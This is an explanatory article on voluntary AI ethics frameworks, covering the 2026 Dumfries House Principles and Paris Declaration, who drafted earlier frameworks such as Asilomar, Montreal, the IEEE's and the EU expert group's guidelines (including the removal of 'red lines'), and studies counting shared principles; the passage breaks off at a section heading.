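# Voluntary AI ethics frameworks: how they were written, what they can require and where accountability begins

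## What a voluntary AI ethics framework is

A voluntary AI ethics framework is a published set of principles or commitments about how people should develop or use artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty of its own for ignoring it. Research charities, professional societies, companies, governments and international organisations have written many such frameworks since the mid-2010s. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic, catalogued the early ones and lists eight for 2017 alone, including texts from a Japanese ministry, a global federation of trade unions and a technology trade association. Frameworks range from a single page of general values, such as fairness or transparency, to long technical policies in which one company describes the tests it will run on its most capable models and what it will do if the results are bad.

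Defenders of these frameworks point out that willing organisations can agree on one in months and across borders, while legislatures take years, and that a public statement gives outsiders something to quote. Critics answer that a company can endorse every word and change nothing. How far each side is right varies considerably between frameworks, so it helps to start by looking closely at one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

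The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence on 4 December 2026. The work began in September, when King Charles III invited AI executives, officials and people from civil society to Dumfries House, the Scottish estate where his charity, the King's Foundation, is based. The guests included Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI developer Google DeepMind, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

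According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the King asked the group to consider whether it could champion a common set of principles. The wording took shape in further talks run by Ditchley, all confidential. At the launch, the King spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" (quoted in LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell what the disagreement was about or who gave way.

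Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. One is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", where "the frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Another is "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". Drawing on a report in Politico, Thesis9 explains that under a third, "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security.

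Even so, the wording is open to interpretation. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), paraphrased the point about ultimate stakes as a demand that humans always be in control of the technology. That is a different demand, because a hospital director can answer for a diagnosis that a machine made in a second with nobody watching, but it would be odd to say the director was in control of it.

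The authors wanted to set down human values and limits that people might use to judge their choices when AI presents new dilemmas. Ditchley writes that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Hassabis valued the initiative for looking past regulation to questions about the values people want to live by, in remarks that The Straits Times carried from Reuters in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

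The Times nicknamed the Dumfries House Principles "Machina Carta", after the charter that English barons made King John accept in 1215. The comparison is too generous, because Magna Carta gave a committee of twenty-five barons authority to seize the king's castles and lands if he broke his word, while Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies follow the Principles.

It is unclear from published accounts whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, crediting the BBC, writes of "signatories" and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Thesis9 also reports that the companies put their names to the text. Ditchley's announcement, however, names only participants in the drafting, from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, a notice for the King's Foundation,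 D'Cruz (2026) thanks the people who attended and contributed but also does not mention signing.

*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. According to KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles*, the outlet AI Weekly found that no firm had formally signed and quoted royal sources who spoke of "voluntary support". These are minor outlets, and their reports alone would not be conclusive. Ditchley and the King's Foundation have not mentioned any signatures either, which is stronger evidence because both had good reason to advertise them.

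On this evidence, the companies took part but did not sign. OpenAI also welcomed the principles in Ditchley's announcement, through George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments, but this does not commit the company to following them.

### Principles and commitments

A principle is a general statement of what matters that does not name an action, such as "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design." KBY Technologies objects that almost any product could meet this principle, because nobody has said what the test is. The line about appeals to a human being comes closer to a usable rule, since anyone can check whether a hospital or a court offers such an appeal, but it still doesn't commit anyone to providing one.

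A commitment fills that gap. It is a statement by a named organisation that it will or will not do something. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, published less than four weeks before the Dumfries text, contains several. The leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it on 9 November 2026 together with the chief executives of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories at the end of the text.

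Only some of the declaration's provisions are promises. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of a model, and they "recognize the importance" of internal governance that includes real-time monitoring and protection for their own researchers. Only "commit" expresses a promise. A signatory with poor monitoring has therefore neglected something it called important, but it has not broken its word as it would have by building no shutdown mechanism.

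Some of the promises are also loosely worded. Developers will support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the signatories do not say who decides what is appropriate. The governments' own promises vary in strength in the same way. They commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, but only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes damage on a large scale.

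### Two senses of "voluntary", and soft law

"Voluntary" means two things here. First, organisations and governments can choose whether to join. Google, Nvidia and Amazon all had people in the Dumfries talks but are not on the list of Paris signatories, and neither are the governments of the United States and China. Second, an organisation that joins and then breaks the text faces no legal punishment under the text itself.

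A framework may give people only one of these two freedoms. No programmer has to join the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for people who work in computing, but a member who violates its code of ethics can lose membership. The Dumfries House Principles give only the other freedom. They address developers whether or not they came to Scotland, so there is nothing to join or decline, but no one is penalized for breaking them.

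People sometimes call a text binding even when both freedoms remain. In September 2026 the White House and major AI developers agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. LaCasse reports that the administration's AI task force and the developers have since set "binding" deadlines for four of its items. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. These dates make a broken commitment easy to spot but don't give anyone the power to punish it, and LaCasse adds that it is unknown what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing them.

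A voluntary framework itself carries no penalties, but its contents can still have legal consequences. A consumer-protection agency may treat a false public promise as deception, and a legislature may later write the framework's words into a statute.

Lawyers call most voluntary AI ethics frameworks soft law, meaning written norms that are intended to guide conduct but are not legally binding. Hard law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, comes with regulators and fines. The standard examples of soft law on AI come from two international organisations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

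Governments that adhere to a voluntary AI ethics framework make a political commitment that no court can order them to keep. They can still have a binding duty to report on it, as UNESCO's member states do under its constitution, which obliges them to report on what they have done about the organization's recommendations.

Soft-law documents also build on one another. The Paris signatories say their work builds on the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023, and on the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

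### Four kinds of text

The texts differ most in their intended audience. General principles are meant for everyone who builds, uses or governs AI. An early example is the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar in California. The Dumfries text is also of this kind, as are the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, although those two are aimed mainly at governments.

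Professional codes apply to individual practitioners. Under the ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, revised in 2018, members should treat violations as inconsistent with membership. The code covers only ACM members, and a company can build and sell an AI system without employing any.

A firm writes company principles for itself and is usually the only judge of whether it has followed them. Google's principles, published in June 2018, combined broad objectives, such as being socially beneficial, with a list of applications the company said it would not pursue, including weapons. One document can therefore contain both principles and commitments.

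Specific company commitments name an action. In July 2023, for example, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have experts test their models before release. The most detailed commitments are in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models against the threshold, having stated in advance which safeguards it must have in place before it goes further with a model that crosses the threshold.

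Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds. Each developer sets its own thresholds and can revise them. Frontier safety frameworks are no longer voluntary everywhere, because California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it.

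| Year | Text | Author | Addressee | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute and conference participants | Researchers, developers, governments | Not binding |
| 2018 | ACM Code of Ethics (revised) | Association for Computing Machinery | Computing professionals | Not law; the ACM can expel members |
| 2018 | Google's AI principles | Google | Google | Not binding; Google can amend them |
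| 2019 | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence | OECD | Adhering governments, AI developers and users | Not binding; political commitment |
| 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Member states | Not binding; states must report |
| 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | White House and seven companies | The companies | Voluntary |
| 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Voluntary when issued |
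| 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | British and South Korean governments, with companies | Companies that joined | Voluntary |
| 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | White House and AI developers | The developers | Deadlines, but no known penalty |
| 2026 | Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | The signatories | Diplomatic statement; no penalty |
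| 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation and participants | Developers and governments in general | Not binding; no published signatories |

None of these texts carries a legal penalty. A few have a partial substitute, such as expulsion from the ACM or the reports that UNESCO's members must submit. The Dumfries House Principles have no such substitute and depend on people remembering them. According to Thesis9, that still has some use, because if a company that welcomed the principles later sells a system with no way to appeal to a human, campaigners and regulators can compare the product with the text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed the principles, but he told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

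Three questions apply to every text in the table. Who wrote it, and who could remove a line before publication? What can its wording require of a developer making a decision? Who, if anyone, can hold that developer to it by demanding an explanation and imposing a consequence if the explanation is inadequate?

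## Who wrote the frameworks and who had the last word

Organisations that publish an AI ethics framework nearly always present it as a collaboration. That term can describe both an employee who attended a two-day meeting and the official who wrote up the result and omitted half of it. Readers can better judge what a particular collaboration involved by asking who chose the participants, who wrote the draft that everyone else responded to, and who could delete a line before publication.

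Outsiders know little about who did the writing or had the last word in the confidential Dumfries House talks. The drafters of several older frameworks left better records, and in one case they quarrelled publicly over a deleted passage.

### Before 2017

Scientists who want to write rules for their own field often point to February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. Some leading biologists had already called for a pause in certain experiments. Over four days, the participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, issued guidelines for its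 grant-holders the following year.

The biologists chose the guests, wrote the statement and approved it. They limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that scientists had been making public policy in private.

In 2010, two British research funders held a smaller meeting of this kind, a retreat for roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and people from industry and the arts. The group wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. One rule was that nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.

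In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico. They produced an open letter about research priorities that contained no rules, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2017) called the institute's next conference a sequel to Puerto Rico. Many of the guests already moved in the same circle. All three of the centre's founders spoke there or sat on panels, and one of them, the investor Jaan Tallinn, had also helped to found the Future of Life Institute.

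### Asilomar again: a convened meeting

That sequel took place in January 2017, at the same conference centre the biologists had used. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes the procedure. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and merged the overlapping ones into a set of principles. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups wrote detailed comments on the list, which led to new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version. The published list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

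The institute chose the participants and controlled the drafting, but any group of more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle. With 100 participants, that would take eleven people. Such a high approval threshold favours statements that almost nobody objects to.

The "Capability Caution" principle shows how a statement on a contested subject can still win agreement. It opens with "There being no consensus" and recommends avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Optimists and sceptics could both accept it because it records their disagreement without settling it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute that he agreed with the principle but was bothered by it. It seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he thought a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Someone who agrees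 despite such reservations still counts towards the 90%.

The Future of Life Institute gave no head count in its account and did not list the rejected principles. A reader would learn more about what divided the participants from those principles than from the 23 that passed.

### Montreal: asking the public

The Université de Montréal sought the views of people who do not build AI. In November 2017 it published a preliminary list of seven values, including well-being, autonomy, privacy and democracy, and for much of 2018 it invited people to debate them. About 500 citizens, specialists and officials took part in workshops, several in public libraries. The organisers handed out short scenarios set in 2025, in settings such as schools, hospitals and police forces, and asked each group what might go wrong and what would help.

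The final Montreal Declaration appeared in December 2018 with ten principles, including prudence, diversity and sustainable development, none of which had been on the first list.

Even so, researchers, most of them from universities, wrote both the first list and the last one. People who attended the library workshops could suggest ideas but could not block any of the wording. People who volunteer a Saturday to discuss algorithms are also not representative of Quebec's population.

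### The IEEE: engineers in committee

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also writes technical standards, including those for Wi-Fi, began its project in 2016. Volunteers formed committees on subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons, and each committee drafted a chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The IEEE published versions for public comment in December 2016 and December 2017, then a "first edition" in March 2019. Some readers of the 2016 version found it too Western, so the organisers recruited more members from Asia and elsewhere.

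The IEEE's process was fairly open to anyone with relevant expertise and enough spare time. Its committees wrote the drafts and decided what to do with the comments. The IEEE published the drafts as the opinions of its volunteers, not as its own position.

The first edition is almost 300 pages long, enough to include nearly everyone's concerns. This spares the writers many arguments over what to cut, but engineers have to work out which parts matter most.

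### The European Commission's expert group

Two European groups worked on AI ethics in 2018, and the smaller one, AI4People, had considerable influence on the larger. AI4People was a committee of academics and policy specialists. Atomium, a Brussels institute, had set it up under Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. Its members read six existing texts, including the Asilomar and Montreal ones, and distilled five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and "explicability". By explicability they meant being able both to understand an AI system and to find out who is accountable for it.

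The larger group was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up in June 2018. The Commission asked it to write both ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI and policy recommendations for governments. Its members included Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who both also belonged to AI4People. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, took its five principles from AI4People, which no government had appointed, and credited Floridi and his co-authors with the concept of "explicability".

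But it did not have the last word. Beneficence was one of the group's most controversial points, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the final guidelines have only four principles. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote the article in her own name.

The European Commission called for up to 30 experts but appointed 52, from 28 countries, and people still disagree about how many of them represented business. Metzinger (2019), a member of the group, showed the European Parliament a count of 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, adds the lobbying associations and puts the business total at 26. The membership changed over time, and Breton (2022), the responsible commissioner, told Parliament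 that the final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. Business therefore had between 44% and 50% of the seats, depending on the count, while only four members were philosophers.

Members from outside business found this lopsided. In EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Thibault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, said that his organisation got in only after a smaller union gave up its place. The Commission had published the selection criteria in its call, so Weber overstated the problem when he said that nobody knew them, but outsiders could not see how officials applied them. According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission originally planned for more civil society members and fewer corporate ones.

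Breton defended the numbers by saying that the two documents covered much more than ethics and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes and sectors.

The group had nine months to finish the guidelines and met nine times. Under its rules, it adopted documents by consensus, but any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Smuha reports that none did.

### The red lines

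Early on, the group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Metzinger told Williams, for *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (2019), that they worked for six months, consulted many experts and produced a document of non-negotiable principles. Klöver and Fanta list four of the proposed bans: research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, the automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

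Metzinger recalled that after they submitted the list, "various industry representatives and others" suddenly insisted that the phrase "red line" could not appear in the guidelines. According to EUobserver, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to take out any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger also said the industry members threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in.

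The drafts support part of this account. A leaked earlier version had a list of "Red Lines for the application of AI", covering uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", as the law firm Freshfields noted in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. In the draft of 18 December 2018, the corresponding section is titled "Critical concerns raised by AI". It opens with an admission that the members had not agreed on how far the listed uses raise concerns, and a request for the public's views.

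All four subjects are still in that draft, but most of the prohibitions are gone. On citizen scoring, the AI HLEG wrote that large-scale scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" when it is disproportionate or conflicts with fundamental rights, and that developers should let people opt out. A government could therefore defend its scoring scheme as proportionate, a defence that a red line would have ruled out. On autonomous weapons, the group backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position and then remarked that such weapons can reduce collateral damage. The passage on disguised systems is the only one that stayed close to a rule, requiring that people always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine.

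The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, and they still referred to "critical concerns". "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the members had added a passage on trade-offs, quoted by Smuha, which states that some fundamental rights are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on a system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged in his own slides that such cases were possible, directly below his complaint that the red lines had gone. But a developer of scoring software can read that passage and decide that it applies to somebody else. The guidelines had lost a list of named applications, which nobody could have misread in this way.

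Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, blamed industry for the deletion. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them. Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) also attributes the removal to industry representatives, who wanted a "positive vision" for AI, but it relies on Metzinger here and so is not independent evidence. The account of the ultimatum rests on Metzinger's word. His phrase "and others" suggests that some members from outside industry also wanted the term gone.

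The other side mostly responded to a different charge, that business had packed the group. DigitalEurope denied to Williams that the group tilted towards industry. On the day the guidelines were published, Bonefeld-Dahl praised them in DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) as the work of "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

In the best defence of the procedure, Smuha argues that the need for consensus stopped any set of members from imposing its views on the rest. That is true of adding sentences, but any bloc could still keep out a sentence the others wanted, and a red line is the kind of sentence that someone will refuse. With close to half the members from business, a majority vote might not have saved the red lines either, but it would have shown who opposed them.

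Metzinger could have refused to sign, but judging by what he wrote that week, he stayed because he thought the document valuable despite its flaws. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. A member who has worked on a text for nine months and thinks it better than any rival has a lot to lose by dissenting, so the absence of dissenting opinions is weak evidence that everyone was content.

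### Other quarrels in the same group

Academics, as well as industry, threatened to walk out. The December draft had a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that might become conscious or improve themselves beyond human control. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in. The section was cut to a footnote stating that some members took such risks seriously while many others thought them unrealistic.

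Smuha does not mention the threat but confirms that the argument was fierce. The members argued until the last hour of their last meeting, and the two sides often did not match the division between business, academia and civil society. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who was not a member, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he helped Metzinger draft some passages towards the end and that none of them survived.

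The Asilomar principles included several on advanced AI, each with 90% support, but the framework written in Brussels two years later covered the subject only in a footnote. The choice of participants explains much of the difference, since the Future of Life Institute was set up to address such risks and had invited many people to Asilomar who shared its concern.

Business representatives did not win every argument. According to EUobserver, Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the European ones, and the other members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor in Vienna, explained that they were angry about Google's conduct and had no objection to the wording itself.

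The red lines returned in June 2019, when the same group used the term in its recommendations to governments and gave examples of uses that it thought the law should prohibit. Angela Daly and colleagues observe in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) that this may weaken the charge of "ethics washing", or using ethics to hold off regulation, but that the omission from the guidelines still matters. It matters because the members were willing to ask legislators for bans but not to tell developers, in the guidelines written for them, that there were things they must not build.

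None of this bound the Commission, which had reserved the right to ignore both documents. It published its own plans for AI policy in February 2020. Two ethicists from the group responded with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background, protesting that the Commission had failed to listen to its experts. The AI Act later banned some of the uses on Metzinger's list, including certain kinds of social scoring.

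### UNESCO: experts draft, states negotiate

UNESCO separated drafting from final approval, which the European group had combined. After its member states asked for a recommendation on AI ethics in 2019, the director-general appointed 24 experts, who wrote a draft in 2020 and revised it following public consultations. The experts then handed the draft to governments, which sent in written comments and negotiated the wording through their delegates in the first half of 2021. The 193 member states adopted the result that November. The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, had no vote.

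The Recommendation says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, even though the experts' draft went through diplomats, some of whose governments run such surveillance systems. China was among the countries that adopted it. This comes closer to a red line than anything the European guidelines say about citizen scoring. It was also easy for states to accept, because no one can penalise them for breaking it and any government can maintain that its own cameras are not "mass surveillance". A company in Brussels may have had more reason to contest the wording of the European guidelines if it expected binding EU rules to follow.

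Another advantage of the procedure is that a delegate who asks for a deletion does so on behalf of a known government, which can be questioned about it at home, at least where there is a free press. When an expert serves in a personal capacity, it is harder to know whose interests besides their own are involved.

### Does joint drafting give a text authority?

Developers who had no part in writing a framework need a reason to care about it. Bonefeld-Dahl offered one for the European guidelines, calling them a breakthrough because such a varied group had produced them. Orgalim, an industry association with a seat in the group, similarly welcomed a set of "consensual ethical principles" in *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach in future EU guidelines* (2019).

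The argument behind these remarks needs three premises. The first is that the drafters were competent, so their judgement is worth more than a random person's. The second is that the people affected by AI had a say, so the text is not just one profession's opinion. The third is that the drafters were independent of the companies they meant to guide, so they did not write the rules to suit themselves. If all three hold, a developer has some reason to follow the text even without having agreed to it.

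Competence is the easiest quality to grant these groups. Asilomar and the IEEE had plenty of people who understood the technology, and AI4People had specialists in ethics and law. But understanding the technology is different from knowing what engineers should be allowed to build, and the European group had only four philosophers among the 52 members writing its ethics guidelines. Pachl also pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection. Smuha's answer is that turning principles into practical steps takes engineers and lawyers as well as philosophers. The group tried to produce such steps in a checklist for developers, but had no time to test it before publication. Members had enough doubts about releasing it that they persuaded the Commission to run a trial with companies and public bodies afterwards. The Montreal organisers relied on another kind of competence, since a nurse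 or a teacher knows things about a hospital or a school that an AI researcher does not.

The frameworks differ more in whom they represented. The Asilomar organisers wanted to discover the shared vision of "the AI community", so they can hardly claim to have spoken for anyone else. Montreal's process was the most representative, although its participants were volunteers, mostly from one Canadian province. The IEEE let outsiders comment, but commenting on hundreds of pages takes time and expertise that few of the people affected have.

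By Breton's count, six members of the European group came from civil society. The group also held an open consultation, which drew over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The comments led the group to add the passage on trade-offs and to extend the guidelines from AI "made in Europe" to all AI in use there. Where commenters contradicted one another, the group's 52 members decided. The Commission also ran an open online forum that fed into the group's work. It had over 3,500 members by mid-2019, and Charlotte Stix warned in *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) that its size might dilute the sensible contributions and reduce the forum's influence.

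The argument is weakest on independence. AI researchers, many of them employed by companies, approved the Asilomar principles, and engineers wrote much of the IEEE's text. The European group had business members, and EUobserver found that at least nine of its academic and civil society members also belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and Google paid for the chair that Andrea Renda, another member, held at the College of Europe. Both men denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said that funders had no influence on his work, and Renda said that Google had played no part in his selection and had never interfered.

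There is no evidence that either of them was wrong about himself. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, raised a better objection, which doesn't depend on anybody's honesty. He told EUobserver that academics who distrust technology companies are less likely to apply for their money, so the funded posts go to people who were already friendly, and their view becomes more common among the people governments consult. This is only a tendency. The digital rights group Access Now also took some money from technology companies and still pushed for red lines. But it is telling that Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compared a large set of guidelines, found none that mentioned industry-funded AI research.

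Defenders of the European group do not really claim that it was independent. Smuha writes that companies belonged in it because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, and would do so only if they chose to. Philosophers could have drafted a stricter text on their own, but companies could have ignored it. A voluntary framework needs the goodwill of the firms it addresses, and its text becomes less independent as its drafters do more to win that goodwill.

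Eugenia Stamboliev and Tim Christiaens think industry gained most from this bargain. In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?* (2024), they argue that the guidelines' central term, "trustworthy AI", is an "empty signifier", a term left open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. Lawyers, ethicists and companies could each find their own goals in it, but Stamboliev and Christiaens read the text as putting the companies' goals first. They still see some value in the exercise, because it built a coalition that later laws could draw on. Their analysis treats ethics and industry as two separate camps, as they admit, and the dispute over long-term risks does not fit that division because it was between two philosophers.

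Companies can take part in drafting without having the power to delete text. A drafting group can ask them what is practicable, invite their comments and record their objections, and still publish a sentence they dislike. The European group did something like this for long-term risks, where it at least disclosed in a footnote that its members disagreed. It could also have printed the red lines, with a note on who opposed them and why, instead of leaving the public to learn about that disagreement from journalists.

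## What the frameworks agree on

The groups that met in Asilomar, Montreal and Brussels worked under different rules but used much of the same vocabulary. Fairness, privacy and transparency recur across dozens of frameworks, which has led many readers to conclude that a global consensus on AI ethics is forming. Within a drafting group, consensus meant that nobody blocked the text, but between frameworks it means that separate groups accept the same word, the same meaning or the same verdict on a particular case.

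If two lenders both publish the principle that AI should be transparent, they agree on a word. They also agree on its meaning if both take it to require that applicants learn why a program turned them down. They agree on how it applies to a case if, for example, they would give the same answer when asked whether a rival explains enough by sending each rejected applicant one line.

People don't need to use the same words to reach the same verdict, and sharing a word doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, a lawyer worried about privacy and a priest worried about dignity may both want cameras out of a changing room. Researchers have mostly counted words and topics, which are the easiest to count, though a few have also compared meanings.

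### Counting principles

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents issued between 2018 and 2025, all from international bodies (the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe). A legal researcher labelled the important concepts in six of them by hand, while software searched all 13 for recurring topics. Of the 75 concepts labelled by hand, 18 appeared in all six documents.

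Fewer groups reached the same view independently than even that overlap suggests. The G20's recommendation follows the OECD's, so two of the six texts are closely related. EU bodies issued eight of the 13. Older frameworks are linked in similar ways. The European expert group, for example, drew on AI4People. A group that borrows a principle does agree with it, but two groups arriving at it separately is better evidence.

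The best-known count is older and much broader. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched four web pages that listed AI guidelines, went through the results of six Google searches and checked the references in everything they found. By April 2019 they had 84 documents. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages, and two then sorted the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles into eleven groups.

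Five of the eleven principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84. The team included texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. American and British organisations issued 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country issued any.

For *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff searched Google and several academic databases and chose a short list of 21 influential documents, leaving out most company policies and most texts with a purely national scope. He counted a topic only if the document discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in very short texts. Accountability, privacy and fairness each met this standard in 17 documents. The published version covers 22 documents, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*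 gives its figures as 82% for privacy and fairness but 77% for accountability.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) argue in *Worldwide AI ethics* that selecting famous texts is a poor way to look for a global consensus, because it excludes the views of anyone who is not already prominent. They merged two public inventories of guidelines and searched the web for more, collecting 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members each coded a share of the documents, and one person then checked all 200. The team sorted the principles they found into 17 groups.

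The larger sample had much the same geographic spread, with 58 documents from the United States and only one from Africa. The team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, which may help to explain why it found just 11 documents from China and one from India. It also looked only for guidelines, which left out views that African governments had expressed in law. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states already had data protection laws.

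Corrêa and colleagues also summarise *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. Fjeld's team kept to 36 prominent documents so that readers could compare them on a chart, and grouped their contents under eight broad themes. The documents included some from Latin America, a region the earlier counts had missed.

| Study | Documents | How the researchers chose them | Regions absent or nearly absent | Most frequent principles |
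|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Link collections, Google, references | Africa, South America | Transparency 87%, justice and fairness 81%, non-maleficence 71%, responsibility 71%, privacy 56% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | Databases, then influence | Africa, South America, Middle East | Accountability, privacy and fairness, 81% each |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Prominence and variety | Africa | Fairness 100%, privacy 97%, accountability 97%, transparency 94% |
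| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Two inventories, web search | Africa, South America, Oceania | Transparency 82.5%, reliability and safety 78%, fairness 75.5% |

Two of the percentages in the last row come from *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a statistical analysis of 200 guidelines under 17 headings. It appears to use the same collection, so it does not add independent evidence.

These four counts mostly cover documents from the late 2010s. Of Corrêa's 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019. None of the four includes the later frontier safety frameworks, which have a narrower subject and use different terms.

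### What the counts can show

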